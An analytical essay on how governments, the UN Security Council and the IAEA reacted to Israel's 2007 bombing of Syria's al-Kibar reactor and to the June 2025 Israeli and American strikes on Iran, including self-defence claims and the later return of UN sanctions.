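Israeli aircraft bombed the site, near the Euphrates river, shortly after midnight on 6 September. NTI's *Al-Kibar (Nuclear)*, a reference page from a Washington nuclear security group, describes the suspected reactor as a copy of North Korea's at Yongbyon, able to make enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. Syria had kept al-Kibar secret from IAEA inspectors, whereas Iraq had told the agency about Osirak.

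Syria was the first to announce the raid. According to Crail's *NK-Syria Nuclear Connection Questionable*, a military spokesman said on state television that morning that air defences had driven off the intruders after they "dropped some ammunition in deserted areas". On 9 September Syria's UN ambassador, Bashar Ja'afari, wrote to the Secretary-General and the Security Council. In the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 9 September 2007 from the Permanent Representative* (2007), he accused Israel of "aggression" and of defying the UN Charter, and said that the bombs had caused no casualties or damage. He warned of serious consequences if the world went on ignoring such acts, but requested only that the UN circulate his letter.

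Syria had behaved differently four years earlier. On the day Israel attacked a site near Damascus in October 2003, Syria's ambassador asked for an emergency Council meeting (Mekdad, *Letter dated 5 October 2003 from the Permanent Representative*, 2003).

Syrian officials gave several accounts of what the bombs hit in 2007, which Weitz (2007) collected in *Israeli Airstrike in Syria*. The targets they named included open desert and an empty warehouse. The vice-president said it was an agricultural research centre belonging to the Arab League, which the centre denied. On 1 October President Bashar al-Assad told the BBC that Israel had bombed an abandoned army base. The officials all denied that Syria had a nuclear site there. An information ministry spokesman said the Israelis "didn't even kill a goat", and argued that a real nuclear site would have had soldiers, scientists and anti-aircraft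 guns around it.

Israel said nothing at first, and its military censor let journalists repeat only what foreign media had already published. Benjamin Netanyahu, then opposition leader, said in a television interview on 19 September that he had backed the operation, and other politicians rebuked him for it. On 3 October, after Assad's interview, Israel acknowledged attacking a military target "deep inside Syria". The censor still barred reports of what the target was.

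The American government was almost as quiet. Anonymous officials told reporters on 11 September that Israel had carried out an air strike deep inside Syria, but the State Department's spokesman would not confirm a report about the target, according to VOA. President George W. Bush twice declined to discuss the raid at press conferences in the following weeks.

### Who spoke up in 2007

North Korea protested most strongly. On 11 September its foreign ministry called the raid a "very dangerous provocation" and offered the Syrian people "full support and solidarity". Some observers took this as a sign that North Koreans had died at the site. But Crail points out that North Korea's state newspaper had used similar language in July 2006, when Israeli aircraft merely flew over Syria.

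Iran's position is less clear. An editorial in The Forward, *Syrian Airspace*, named Iran and North Korea as the only countries that came to Syria's defence. Weitz found no formal Iranian comment on the attack. Iran's parliamentary speaker mentioned it on 9 October, but mainly to deny that Israel had meant it as a signal to Iran. If Iran defended its ally that autumn, it seems to have done so informally.

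The Arab League protested against Israel's "unacceptable maneuvers", according to The Forward. This counts as a condemnation on the scale used here, though the phrase could describe an unwelcome flight as easily as a bombing. Weitz found that no Arab government except Syria's commented formally. The Egyptian weekly *Al-Ahram* wrote of the Arab world's "synchronized silence".

Turkey had its own grievance, because Israeli aircraft had dropped fuel tanks on its side of the Syrian border. An Egyptian analyst noted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Israel sends Middle East a message with Syrian airstrike* that Turkey had still not condemned the raid by 19 September. In October Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, apologised to Turkey because Israeli aircraft might have entered its airspace, according to Solar Daily, but the apology did not cover the bombing of Syria.

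Russia did not raise the matter in the Security Council, and one of its deputy foreign ministers reportedly urged Syria to do no more than send a letter of protest. China postponed a session of the Six-Party Talks on North Korea's nuclear weapons. The Forward took this as a protest against North Korea's suspected work in Syria, but the reports that Weitz cites suggest China was worried that the Americans would confront the North Koreans and spoil the talks.

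European governments were quiet too. When France's foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, warned of another war in the Middle East shortly after the raid, he was talking about Iran's nuclear programme and its threats against Israel.

The most persistent critic was Mohamed ElBaradei, who spoke as Director General of the IAEA and not for a government. On 15 September the agency announced that it knew of no undeclared nuclear site in Syria and asked any country with information to hand it over. On 28 October ElBaradei told CNN that "to bomb first and then ask questions later" undermined the inspection system and would not resolve any suspicion (JTA, *Israel, IAEA spar*, 2007). He did not judge whether Syria had been building a reactor, but he complained that Israel had made it much harder to find out.

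### What came out in 2008, 2011 and 2018

On 24 April 2008 the Bush administration ended its silence and briefed Congress and the IAEA. American officials showed photographs taken inside the building before the raid, and said they were highly confident that it had contained a reactor. NTI reports that they were less sure Syria wanted it for weapons. The design was unsuitable for research or generating electricity, but American officials had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the fuel. Syria replied that the United States had also been sure about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion.

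ElBaradei criticised everyone involved. In a statement issued through the IAEA (2008), he deplored the failure to give inspectors the information in time, noted that Syria had a duty to report any reactor it planned or built, and said Israel's use of force had undermined "the due process of verification". In June he told the agency's Board of Governors it was "deeply regrettable" that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts (UN News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief dispatches team to Syria*, 2008). He later went further, saying in *Newsweek* that Israel had "violated the rules of international law" (Benhorin, in *Elbaradei*).

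Few governments protested the bombing. At a Washington panel in July 2008, the non-proliferation expert Leonard Spector called the muted international reaction "quite striking", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Nuclear Reactor* (2008).

By the time IAEA inspectors reached the site on 23 June 2008, Syria had bulldozed much of a neighbouring hill over the remains and put up a new building on top. The inspectors still found particles of processed uranium. Syria suggested that these came from Israeli bombs, which the IAEA thought unlikely. Syria allowed no second visit and, in August 2009, stopped answering the agency's letters about the site. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The next month the agency's Board found Syria in breach of its safeguards obligations and reported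 it to the Security Council, while Israel faced no formal proceedings over the bombing.

Israel finally confirmed on 21 March 2018 that it had destroyed the reactor. *Israel Confirms Syria Reactor Strike* (Davenport) reported that Netanyahu, by then prime minister, said Israel had "prevented Syria from developing nuclear capability" and would keep to its policy of stopping enemies from acquiring nuclear weapons. Twelve days later, *The Al-Kibar Strike* (Chachko 2018) found that the admission had prompted no further condemnation.

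### How silence could prevent a war

Israel's leaders kept quiet mainly to give Assad a way to avoid retaliating, according to the legal scholar Chachko's summary of interviews they gave in 2018.

If Israel had announced that it had just destroyed a secret Syrian reactor, Syrians and their allies would have learned that Assad had lost an enormous project and failed to protect it. He would then have had to retaliate, and risk a war that he would probably lose, or do nothing and look weak. Because Israel stayed silent, he could instead say that the bombs had fallen on empty desert, and so avoid retaliating without looking weak.

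The raid was never much of a secret, however. Syria had announced it, and on 18 September the *New York Times* cited American and Israeli experts who described the target as part of a basic nuclear programme. Israel was withholding only its official confirmation, but this still helped Assad because it let his officials dismiss the newspaper reports as rumours. The vice-president accused people of inventing details about the raid to justify a future attack on Syria. He would have found it harder to dismiss a speech by Israel's prime minister. The plan also depended on the American government, which could have spoiled it at any time but said nothing official about the reactor for more than seven months.

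Assad did not retaliate with force. He told the BBC that Syria had the right to respond, but that this did not have to mean "missile for missile and bomb for bomb". It is hard to know how much Israel's silence contributed. Analysts whom Weitz cites gave other reasons for his restraint: Syria was isolated, Russia opposed any escalation, and Assad's army would probably have lost. The Israeli officials were also speaking eleven years later, about an operation they were proud of. But they probably did not make up the motive afterwards, since commentators had already suggested it in the autumn of 2007.

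Christine Gray, an international lawyer, had suggested that Israel may have stayed silent because it did not think it had a plausible legal defence. But Chachko thinks the interviews show that law was not the main concern. She adds that Israel had still not published any legal justification for the raid.

Israel's silence also helped other governments by making it much easier for them to say nothing. The United States had angered Israel by voting to condemn it in 1981, but in 2007 Bush could simply decline to comment. If Israel had given an official account of the route, Turkey would have had to either denounce Israel for crossing its territory or look like an accomplice. European governments did not have to decide whether they objected more to the bombing or to the reactor. There is no sign that Israel planned its silence for their sake.

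### Which explanations still work after 2008 and 2018?

Four explanations account reasonably well for the lack of protest in the first few weeks, but less well for its persistence after governments learned what Israel had bombed.

The lack of an Israeli legal claim does not seem enough to explain why so few governments protested. In 1981 Israel had openly claimed self-defence, so a government that said nothing might have seemed to agree, whereas in 2007 Israel offered no argument to reject. But governments can condemn an attack without a confession, as North Korea and ElBaradei showed. The quiet also continued after the White House publicly attributed the raid to Israel in April 2008. In 2018 Netanyahu took credit for the raid and restated a policy that implied more such attacks, which gave governments plenty to answer. Israel still made no legal claim, and the raid was old news by then.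 Those two facts may explain the lack of protest in 2018, but if so, much of the explanation is the raid's age rather than the missing claim.

Syria's wish to avoid scrutiny is a more convincing explanation. A Council meeting would have invited questions about what had stood on the site while Syria was burying the evidence. This would explain why Syria reported the bombing as little more than a violation of its airspace. The journalist Robin Wright similarly suggested on the July 2008 panel that Syria and North Korea had feared publicity about their own illicit work.

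Syria could have had reasons other than concealment for not requesting a meeting in 2007. Its foreign minister, Walid Moallem, told the General Assembly that autumn that the Security Council would encourage Israel by failing to condemn the raid, according to UN News' *Syrian Foreign Minister says Security Council should condemn Israeli acts*. He evidently wanted a condemnation, though perhaps not the inquiry that might come with it. After another Israeli strike, in January 2013, Syria again sent letters without requesting a meeting, as Lee reported in *After Israeli Strike, Syria Says No Meeting Requested, Media Reports False*. The bulldozed hill is therefore better evidence of what Syria wanted to hide than the missing request.

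Syria's secrecy also explains why the quiet lasted. After the American disclosure, Syria kept denying that the reactor had existed, so it could hardly demand compensation for it, as Iraq had done for Osirak. It also could not claim to have followed the rules, which had been Iraq's best argument. Syrian officials were still saying nothing in the hours after Israel admitted the strike in 2018. But Syria's secrecy cannot fully explain why other governments kept quiet. Syria had told all UN members that Israel had dropped bombs on its territory, and any government could have called that unlawful without knowing what they had hit.

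Many commentators concluded that Arab governments were glad to see the reactor gone. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and others resented Syria's alliance with Iran and its interference in Lebanon. An Egyptian analyst told The Christian Science Monitor at the time that he thought Saudi Arabia had been happy about the strike. *Arab leaders mum after Israel claims Syrian reactor strike* (Siryoti, 2018) quotes an unnamed Egyptian official as saying that Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's president in 2007, "didn't shed any tears" over the reactor. This evidence is thin, because the official was speaking to an Israeli newspaper long after the event, and some of the commentators had inferred approval from the silence they were trying to explain.

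Private approval of the bombing is not enough to explain the silence. If any governments in the region were privately relieved by the Osirak raid in 1981, they still condemned it. A government that privately welcomes an attack can keep quiet only if silence will do it little harm. Iraq demanded support in every forum it could find in 1981, whereas Syria demanded much less in 2007 and Israel did not boast about the strike.

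By 2018 Arab governments also had newer reasons to stay silent. The Egyptian official said that President Abdel Fattah el-Sissi had told senior officials not to comment. An election was days away, and the press had reported that Israel was secretly bombing Islamic State fighters in Egypt's Sinai with Sissi's approval. A Jordanian official pointed out that the Saudi crown prince was in the United States, where he hoped to discuss building nuclear reactors. None of these Arab motives explains why Europe, Latin America and most of Asia said so little.

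The fourth explanation is that governments did not know what Israel had hit, which was largely true in September 2007. Reporters suggested a nuclear site, chemical weapons, arms for the Lebanese group Hezbollah, or a rehearsal for bombing Iran, so a careful foreign ministry had good reason to wait. But by late October a research institute had published satellite photographs of the likely site, and in April 2008 the American government released its evidence. Some doubt was still reasonable, especially after the false claims about Iraq, and the IAEA did not reach its conclusion until 2011. Ignorance can therefore explain much of the silence in the first weeks, a little of it in 2008 and none of it in 2018.

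The American disclosure may have made governments less likely to protest because it revealed two offences. Israel had bombed Syria, and Syria had probably built a secret reactor with help from North Korea. Condemning only the bombing could look like taking Syria's side. ElBaradei avoided this by criticising both countries, but he had an inspection system to defend. Most governments had no such duty, and nobody was asking them to vote.

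Some of the larger powers also had a diplomatic reason to avoid the subject. On 3 October 2007 North Korea promised in the Six-Party Talks not to transfer nuclear technology to anyone. The other governments in the talks did not want to endanger this progress by asking what North Korea had been doing in Syria. South Korea's negotiator asked what more there was to discuss after such a promise. This helps to explain the caution of the United States, China and Russia in 2007 and 2008, but not their caution in 2018, nine years after North Korea abandoned the talks.

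Spector suggested more broadly at the July 2008 panel that observers were "recalibrating" their reactions because of Bush's doctrine of striking threats early. That is hard to reconcile with the anger many governments showed when Bush applied the doctrine to Iraq in 2003. Al-Kibar was easier to ignore than Iraq because the raid was over in one night and did not start a war.

Later events made Syria even less attractive to defend. Assad's government killed large numbers of civilians in the civil war that began in 2011, and Islamic State controlled the area around al-Kibar for a time. Chachko suggests that by 2018, when Israel admitted the bombing, few governments wanted to insist on Assad's sovereign rights, and they could see that Islamic State might otherwise have captured the reactor. This may explain their reaction to the admission, but it cannot explain why so few protested in 2007.

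Governments had another chance to revisit the raid in September 2026. Rebels had overthrown Assad in December 2024, and the new Syrian government had let inspectors excavate the site. It had also shown them a hidden store of about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said the reactor's design was "very efficient" at making material for bombs. On 9 September the Board voted unanimously to end its investigation, and reporters outside heard applause, according to Liechtenstein's (2026) *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe*. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) praised Syria's openness. The Board also reported Iran to the Security Council that day. *Iran Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), from Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna, repeated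 Iran's condemnation of Israel's attacks on Syria and its call for the aggressor to be held accountable.

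## How did governments divide over the June 2025 strikes on Iran?

The UN Security Council adopted no text on the June 2025 strikes on Iran. Six of its fifteen members condemned Israel's opening attack, five expressed concern without clearly blaming Israel, and four offered an excuse for it. When the United States also struck Iran nine days later, five members condemned the US strikes and the rest mostly asked for restraint. Several governments outside the Council that had strongly condemned Israel responded noticeably more mildly to the United States. UN sanctions on Iran were back in force by the end of September.

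### Twelve days of war

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to declare Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and two members did not vote. It was the first such finding against Iran in nearly 20 years, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) of 19 June. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States had proposed the resolution after the agency reported on Iranian activities at undeclared sites. Iran said in response that it would open a new enrichment plant, and Israel attacked several hours later.

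Iran was also negotiating with the United States through Oman at the time, and a sixth round of talks was due on 15 June. Washington had proposed that Iran give up enriching uranium at home and join a regional consortium instead. Iran seemed about to refuse.

The attack was much larger than the raids of 1981 and 2007. That afternoon, a UN official told the Security Council's *9936th meeting* (2025) that the Israeli military had reported sending more than 200 aircraft against about 100 targets in the opening strikes. Israel killed the chief of staff of Iran's armed forces, the head of its Revolutionary Guards and several nuclear scientists. At Natanz, Iran's largest enrichment site, it destroyed the above-ground plant where Iran was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, and over the following days Israel also began striking energy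 sites and the state broadcaster.

Israel could not do much damage to Fordow, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain, but the United States could. On the night of 21 to 22 June it dropped a dozen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and two on Natanz, and fired cruise missiles at the Isfahan research complex, where Iran had stored most of its highly enriched uranium. President Donald Trump said the sites were "completely and totally obliterated", but the IAEA could not verify the damage at Fordow, and nobody outside Iran knew where the uranium was, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) of 23 June.

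By then Iran's health ministry had counted 430 dead, and Israel had counted 25. On 23 June Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar. A ceasefire took hold the next day.

### What the fifteen members said

The Council held three emergency meetings, all at Iran's request. At the first, on 13 June, Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan condemned Israel outright. Algeria and Pakistan also used the word "aggression", which the Council had avoided in 1981, and Pakistan cited the General Assembly's 1974 definition of the term. Guyana, which chaired the meeting, was milder but said that the attack contravened the principles of the UN Charter, which counts as condemnation on the scale used here.

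Sierra Leone's position is harder to classify. Its ambassador, Michael Imran Kanu, began by deploring "the unlawful use of force in contravention of the Charter", but when he turned to the agenda he said only that such strikes raised "significant concerns under international law". Since the meeting was about one use of force, his opening remark was presumably aimed at Israel, so this report counts it as a condemnation.

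Two members used the word "condemn" but did not direct it at any party. South Korea condemned "all actions" that plunged the region into danger, and Slovenia condemned "any military escalation". Slovenia came closer to blaming Israel, since its ambassador also called strikes on civilian infrastructure unacceptable and said there was "only one legitimate option", a political solution. Panama, Somalia and Denmark asked for restraint, though Denmark's ambassador spent much of her speech on Iran's violations.

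France and Greece reaffirmed Israel's right "to protect itself and ensure its security". The British ambassador, Barbara Woodward, was "deeply concerned" by the strikes but added that Israel "needs to protect its people and security". None of the three said that Israel was exercising self-defence, the term used in the UN Charter. They gave a reason for the attack without taking a position on Israel's legal claim. This interpretation may read too much into the verb "protect", although foreign ministries choose such words carefully.

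The American delegate, McCoy Pitt, was also cautious. He said that every nation had the right to defend itself and that Israel had "advised us" that it needed to act in self-defence. He added that the United States had known about the attack in advance but had not taken part. Outside the chamber, Trump openly welcomed the attack.

No member proposed an end to arms sales to Israel, or sanctions, which some members had wanted in 1981.

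The second meeting, on 20 June, did little to change governments' positions. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia backed Iran's request for it, and Turkey and Venezuela asked to take part. Rafael Grossi of the IAEA warned that a direct hit on the Bushehr power station would release a great deal of radioactivity. That day, the foreign ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom met Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, in Geneva. Trump had said on 19 June that he would decide within two weeks whether to attack, and he decided two days later.

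The third meeting followed the American strikes, and the United Nations' *United States Bombing of Iran’s Nuclear Facilities Marks ‘Perilous Turn’* summarises the speeches. Russia accused Washington of "wholesale disregard" for the UN Charter and recalled Colin Powell's 2003 presentation to the Council on Iraq's supposed weapons. China asked members to support a draft condemning the attacks. Dawn's *Pakistan-backed Security Council resolution seeks immediate de-escalation* (2025) reported that Pakistan's ambassador told the Council his country had condemned the strikes. Pakistan had announced only a day or so earlier that it would nominate Trump for the Nobel Peace Prize.

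Algeria's delegate said any attack on peaceful nuclear facilities violates the UN Charter. Sierra Leone's delegate said the United States had acted without the Security Council's authorisation and without clearly invoking self-defence against an imminent attack. For Guyana, the summary reports only a warning against a "tit for tat loop of violence".

| Reaction in the Council | Israel's strikes, 13 June | US strikes, 22 June |
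|---|---|---|
| Expressed understanding | France, Greece, United Kingdom, United States | None |
| Concern or a call for restraint | Denmark, Panama, Slovenia, Somalia, South Korea | Denmark, France, Greece, Guyana, Panama, Slovenia, Somalia, South Korea, United Kingdom |
| Condemnation | Algeria, China, Guyana, Pakistan, Russia, Sierra Leone | Algeria, China, Pakistan, Russia, Sierra Leone |
| Attacker | Not a member | United States |

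The table makes the European members look more neutral on 22 June than they were. France asked Iran not to retaliate and to halt its nuclear escalation. Denmark asked Iran to return to negotiations, and Greece wanted inspectors to check Iran's uranium. Russia's ambassador said it was hypocritical to ask Iran for restraint when Iran had not bombed anyone's nuclear plants. Iran's ambassador asked how his country could return to talks it had never left.

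### The draft that named nobody

At the third meeting Russia, China and Pakistan announced a draft resolution. According to Dawn's account of the text, the Council would have condemned "in the strongest terms" the attacks on Iran's safeguarded nuclear sites, demanded an immediate and unconditional ceasefire, and called for the protection of civilians. It would also have urged a deal to keep Iran's nuclear programme peaceful in return for lifting all sanctions on Iran, including those imposed by individual countries.

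The sponsors named neither Israel nor the United States, as The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Meets on Iran* (2025) noted. They did not publicly explain why, but several reasons seem likely. Only five members had condemned the American strikes, so to reach nine votes the sponsors needed four more from governments such as Guyana, Somalia, Panama, Slovenia and South Korea, which had shown no wish to accuse Washington by name. Referring only to "attacks" also let the text cover both countries' strikes. And if the draft had reached nine votes, the United States would have had to veto a call for a ceasefire to block it, which would have looked worse than vetoing an accusation.

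The demand to lift sanctions was a strange thing to include if the sponsors wanted nine votes. It was bound to put off the European members, who were preparing to restore UN sanctions, and the United States would never have accepted it. The sponsors may have meant to bargain it away, or they may have cared more about putting their position on record than about winning.

Council members had until 6 pm on 23 June to comment on the draft. The ceasefire the next day made its most urgent demand moot. Security Council Report's *July 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists every Council meeting on Iran in June, and all were briefings, so the sponsors did not bring the draft to a vote that month and the United States did not have to use its veto.

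On 13 June, Iran's ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, reminded the Council that it had unanimously condemned the Osirak raid in 1981 and asked it to do the same again. He argued that Israel would not have attacked Iran if the Council had enforced the 1981 resolution, which Pakistan also cited. The United States had wanted a resolution in 1981 and had only limited its contents, but in 2025 it supported Israel and then struck Iran itself.

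### What the groups agreed on

Governments also issued statements in groups. These are useful for seeing what a set of countries could all accept, but they can hide disagreements.

On 16 June, three days into the war, G7 leaders meeting in Canada affirmed that Israel "has a right to defend itself" and called Iran "the principal source of regional instability and terror". They did not mention the UN Charter. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, went much further the next day and openly supported Israel, telling a television interviewer that it was doing the "dirty work" for all of us.

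The European Union's 27 members agreed only on a joint statement that urged all sides to show restraint and respect international law, without saying who had broken it. A stronger text would have been difficult because members held different positions. Among the four on the Security Council, France and Greece spoke of Israel's right to protect itself, Denmark focused on Iran's violations, and Slovenia said that force was not a legitimate option.

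On 16 June, about twenty Arab and Muslim states, brought together by Egypt, declared their "categorical rejection and condemnation" of Israel's attacks. They included Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, which had established relations with Israel in 2020. Both had already condemned Israel three days earlier through the Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of six Arab monarchies. Kuwait's ambassador, speaking for the group, told the UN Security Council that the attack was a flagrant violation of Iran's sovereignty and a "dangerous precedent". This was a striking change from 2007, when Arab governments hardly commented on the bombing of Syria's reactor, especially since the Gulf monarchies had long regarded Iran as a threat.

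Israeli aircraft had crossed Iraqi airspace to reach Iran, and Iraq's ambassador asked the Council to condemn that as well.

On 14 June, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that includes China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Iran, issued a statement strongly condemning Israel's strikes. India's foreign ministry said the same day that India had taken no part in the discussions on the statement, and pointed to India's own statement, which urged both sides to avoid escalation. India buys weapons from Israel and has long-standing ties with Iran, so it had reasons to avoid taking sides.

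India stayed out only until 6 July, when it joined the other members of BRICS, a group of large developing economies that includes Iran, in condemning the strikes on Iran since 13 June as a violation of international law. The BRICS leaders did not name the attackers, but on 1 September India also signed the Shanghai group's summit declaration, which condemned Israel and the United States by name. Trump had doubled tariffs on Indian goods to 50 per cent a few days earlier, which may have made the wording easier for India to accept, though India also wanted to repair its relations with China, the summit's host.

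African governments were divided. The chairperson of the African Union Commission expressed deep concern and called for an end to the fighting. The Security Council's three African members and Guyana often deliver one joint statement, but on 13 June they spoke separately. Algeria called the attack aggression, while Somalia recognised the right to self-defence without specifying which country had that right.

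Six members of the Non-Aligned Movement, which had demanded sanctions on Israel in 1981, sat on the UN Security Council in June 2025. Four condemned Israel's attack, but Panama and Somalia did not. On 13 June Panama's ambassador said he could not yet draw firm conclusions from the available facts.

### Harsher on Israel than on the United States

The Gulf monarchies changed their tone within nine days. On 13 June they condemned Israel and accused it of a flagrant violation. On 22 June Kuwait's ambassador, again speaking for all six, called for "an immediate cessation of military actions" and maximum restraint, according to the United Nations summary. Saudi Arabia said it was following the American strikes with "great concern", and recalled in the same statement that on 13 June, after Israel's strikes, it had condemned violations of Iran's sovereignty.

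Oman was the exception. It had been hosting the talks between Iran and the United States, and it condemned the American strikes directly.

Most Gulf monarchies host American forces and rely on them for protection, which is probably the main reason for the change. Another reason is that the United States bombed three nuclear sites in one night, whereas Israel had killed commanders and scientists and was still bombing cities. Gulf governments also expected Iran to retaliate against American bases on their territory, so by 22 June they may have cared more about calming the conflict than about assigning blame. When Iran fired at the base in Qatar, Saudi Arabia immediately condemned the attack in the strongest terms, although Qatar reported no casualties. The Gulf states faced the same problem on a far larger scale in the 2026 war.

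Japan shifted in a similar way, though it had no Iranian missiles to worry about. On 13 June its foreign minister, Takeshi Iwaya, condemned Israel's use of force as unacceptable. Three days later Japan signed the G7 statement on Israel's right to defend itself. After the American strikes the prime minister, Shigeru Ishiba, said a legal judgement was difficult. Japan depends on the United States for its defence, and there is no obvious legal theory under which Israel's attack was clearly wrong but the American one was too hard to assess. Australia was alarmed by Israel's attack but supported the American one. Its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said on 23 June that his government supported action to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon.

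Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, said on 22 June that Iran could never be allowed to develop a nuclear weapon and that the United States had taken action to "alleviate that threat". He did not call the strikes lawful or say that he supported them, but his wording treated the threat as real and the strikes as useful against it. On the scale used here, his statement counts as expressed understanding, close to open support. It was more favourable to the strikes than anything Woodward said in the Council that day, when she stressed that Britain had not taken part and wanted de-escalation.

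The formula let Starmer avoid the legal question. To call the strikes self-defence, he would have had to accept a much looser idea of imminence than Britain applied to the Osirak raid. He would have accused Britain's closest ally of a serious breach if he had called them unlawful, and made it awkward to let American aircraft use British bases later. In a radio interview the next day, his foreign secretary, David Lammy, repeatedly declined to say whether the strikes were legal.

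France's president, Emmanuel Macron, did answer, saying on 23 June that one could see some legitimacy in neutralising Iran's nuclear facilities, but that the American strikes had no legal basis. France thus expressed understanding for the strikes while calling them unlawful, much as the United States had done over Osirak. Macron faced no visible repercussions, which suggests that Starmer could have been more candid, although France relies less than Britain on the United States for defence and intelligence.

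### The claims of self-defence

On 17 June, four days into the war, Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, sent the Security Council the letter that Article 51 requires. He claimed Israel was acting against an "existential and imminent threat" from Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. He wrote that diplomacy had failed and that the operation was a last resort in "the last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons.

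Israel's ambassador, Danny Danon, had already set out the factual case on 13 June. He said that Iran's enrichment level put it within days of having material for several bombs, and that it had worked on detonators and warhead designs. He also described a plan by Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas for a joint assault, first with mass missile fire and then with raids across Israel's borders. He called the plan operational and close to execution. If true, this would have been better evidence of an imminent attack than anything Israel offered in 1981, but Danon gave the Council no documents to check. Iran would also still have had to turn the enriched uranium into metal, build a working device and fit it to a missile, and Danon did not say how long this would take.

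Critics mostly disputed Israel's claim that it had no other option. Algeria, Russia and Pakistan pointed to the negotiations due to resume two days after the strikes began. The United States had criticised the Osirak raid on the same ground, that Israel had alternatives. Israel's case in 2025 looks weak by that standard, because the strikes interrupted Iran's talks with the United States. Danon replied that Israel had waited for years while Iran used diplomacy to buy time.

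Algeria also rejected pre-emptive strikes in principle. Its ambassador, Amar Bendjama, said that "the only thing that pre-emptive action can prevent is peace". Like many speakers in 1981, he noted that Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But that argument was weaker for Iran than for Iraq, where inspectors had found no uranium missing. Grossi told the Council that nobody should attack nuclear facilities under any circumstances, but his Board had found Iran in breach the day before. Denmark, France, Panama and South Korea mentioned that finding. Russia accused the Western governments behind it of encouraging Israel to attack.

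The scale of the operation caused a further difficulty for Israel. Sa'ar said it aimed to remove the nuclear and missile threat, but Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu suggested that it could also bring down Iran's government. Israel also bombed the state broadcaster, which seems unlikely to have delayed a nuclear weapon.

The American ambassador, Dorothy Shea, made a different claim, telling the Security Council on 22 June that the United States had acted "to aid our ally Israel in our inherent right of collective self-defence". She repeated the argument in a letter five days later. Collective self-defence means helping a state that is itself entitled to use force, so the American claim depended on the Israeli one. If Israel's attack of 13 June was unlawful, Iran's missile strikes were self-defence, at least where they hit military targets, and the United States was helping the aggressor.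 The American claim is much easier to make if Israel's attack was lawful, or if the two countries had already been at war for some time, as some Israeli scholars argued.

Shea also said the United States was defending its own citizens and interests. She cited decades of Iranian hostility and the Americans whom Iranian-backed groups had killed in Iraq and Afghanistan. She did not point to an attack on the United States that was under way or about to start, and Sierra Leone's ambassador noticed the omission.

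In one of its own letters, dated 18 June, Iran called Israel's operation "deliberate, premeditated, and large-scale" aggression, carried out in full coordination with the United States, and claimed a right to self-defence until the attacks ended. It asked the Council for binding measures. On 13 June, Russia and Pakistan endorsed Iran's right to defend itself, but neither announced any military help.

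Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, was one of the few senior officials in Europe to say that the American strikes did not break international law. Most governments allied with the United States or Israel, like Starmer's, talked about Iran's nuclear programme rather than whether the strikes were legal.

### Inspectors out, sanctions back

Iran accused IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi of preparing the ground for the attack, and on 2 July its president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The remaining inspectors left Iran two days later. A few returned in late August, but only to the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

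This mattered because France, Germany and the United Kingdom had until 18 October 2025 to trigger the return of UN sanctions on Iran. In 2015 Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and the Security Council had endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. Under that resolution, any participant in the deal could complain that Iran was not keeping its promises. UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, a process diplomats call the "snapback". Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution to keep them lifted.

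The three governments had threatened before the war to trigger the snapback. Over the summer they offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, let inspectors back in and accounted for its highly enriched uranium. The last two conditions concerned access that Iran had cut off because of the bombing. Iran was very unlikely to show the IAEA where its surviving uranium was while it expected Israel to strike again. On 28 August the three governments triggered the snapback.

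Iran tried to stop the return of UN sanctions with an agreement it signed with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September. A supporter of Iran's position told the Security Council that the agreement covered every nuclear facility in the country, including the bombed ones, according to the United Nations' *10006th Meeting (PM)*. The Europeans wanted actual inspections, which had not taken place.

The Council voted on two draft resolutions. On 19 September South Korea, which held the presidency, put forward the resolution needed to keep sanctions lifted, and on 26 September Russia proposed delaying their return. Both drafts received four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions (SCProcedure, *Multiple draft resolutions put to a vote on the same immediate issue*, 2025), so they failed without the need for a veto. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for both drafts, while Guyana and South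 Korea abstained.

Sierra Leone, which had objected to both the Israeli and the American strikes, voted against Iran both times. Somalia and Slovenia, which had warned against using force, also voted against Iran both times. These governments evidently did not think the strikes excused Iran from its nuclear obligations. Their votes are consistent with their criticism in June and make it harder to dismiss that criticism as mere sympathy for Iran.

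The sanctions returned on 28 September. A British delegate later told the Council that six of its older resolutions had come back into force, according to a United Nations transcript. Russia and China argued that the three European governments had not followed the required procedure, and refused to accept the result.

Israel and the United States faced no comparable measure. In September, Iran, Russia, China and three other countries had proposed a resolution at the IAEA's General Conference that would have condemned the attacks. Iran withdrew the text before a vote, and its ambassador said that Washington had put members under "severe pressure and intimidation" (L'Orient Today, *Iran withdraws draft resolution to ban attacks on nuclear facilities*). Iran may also have feared a poor result.

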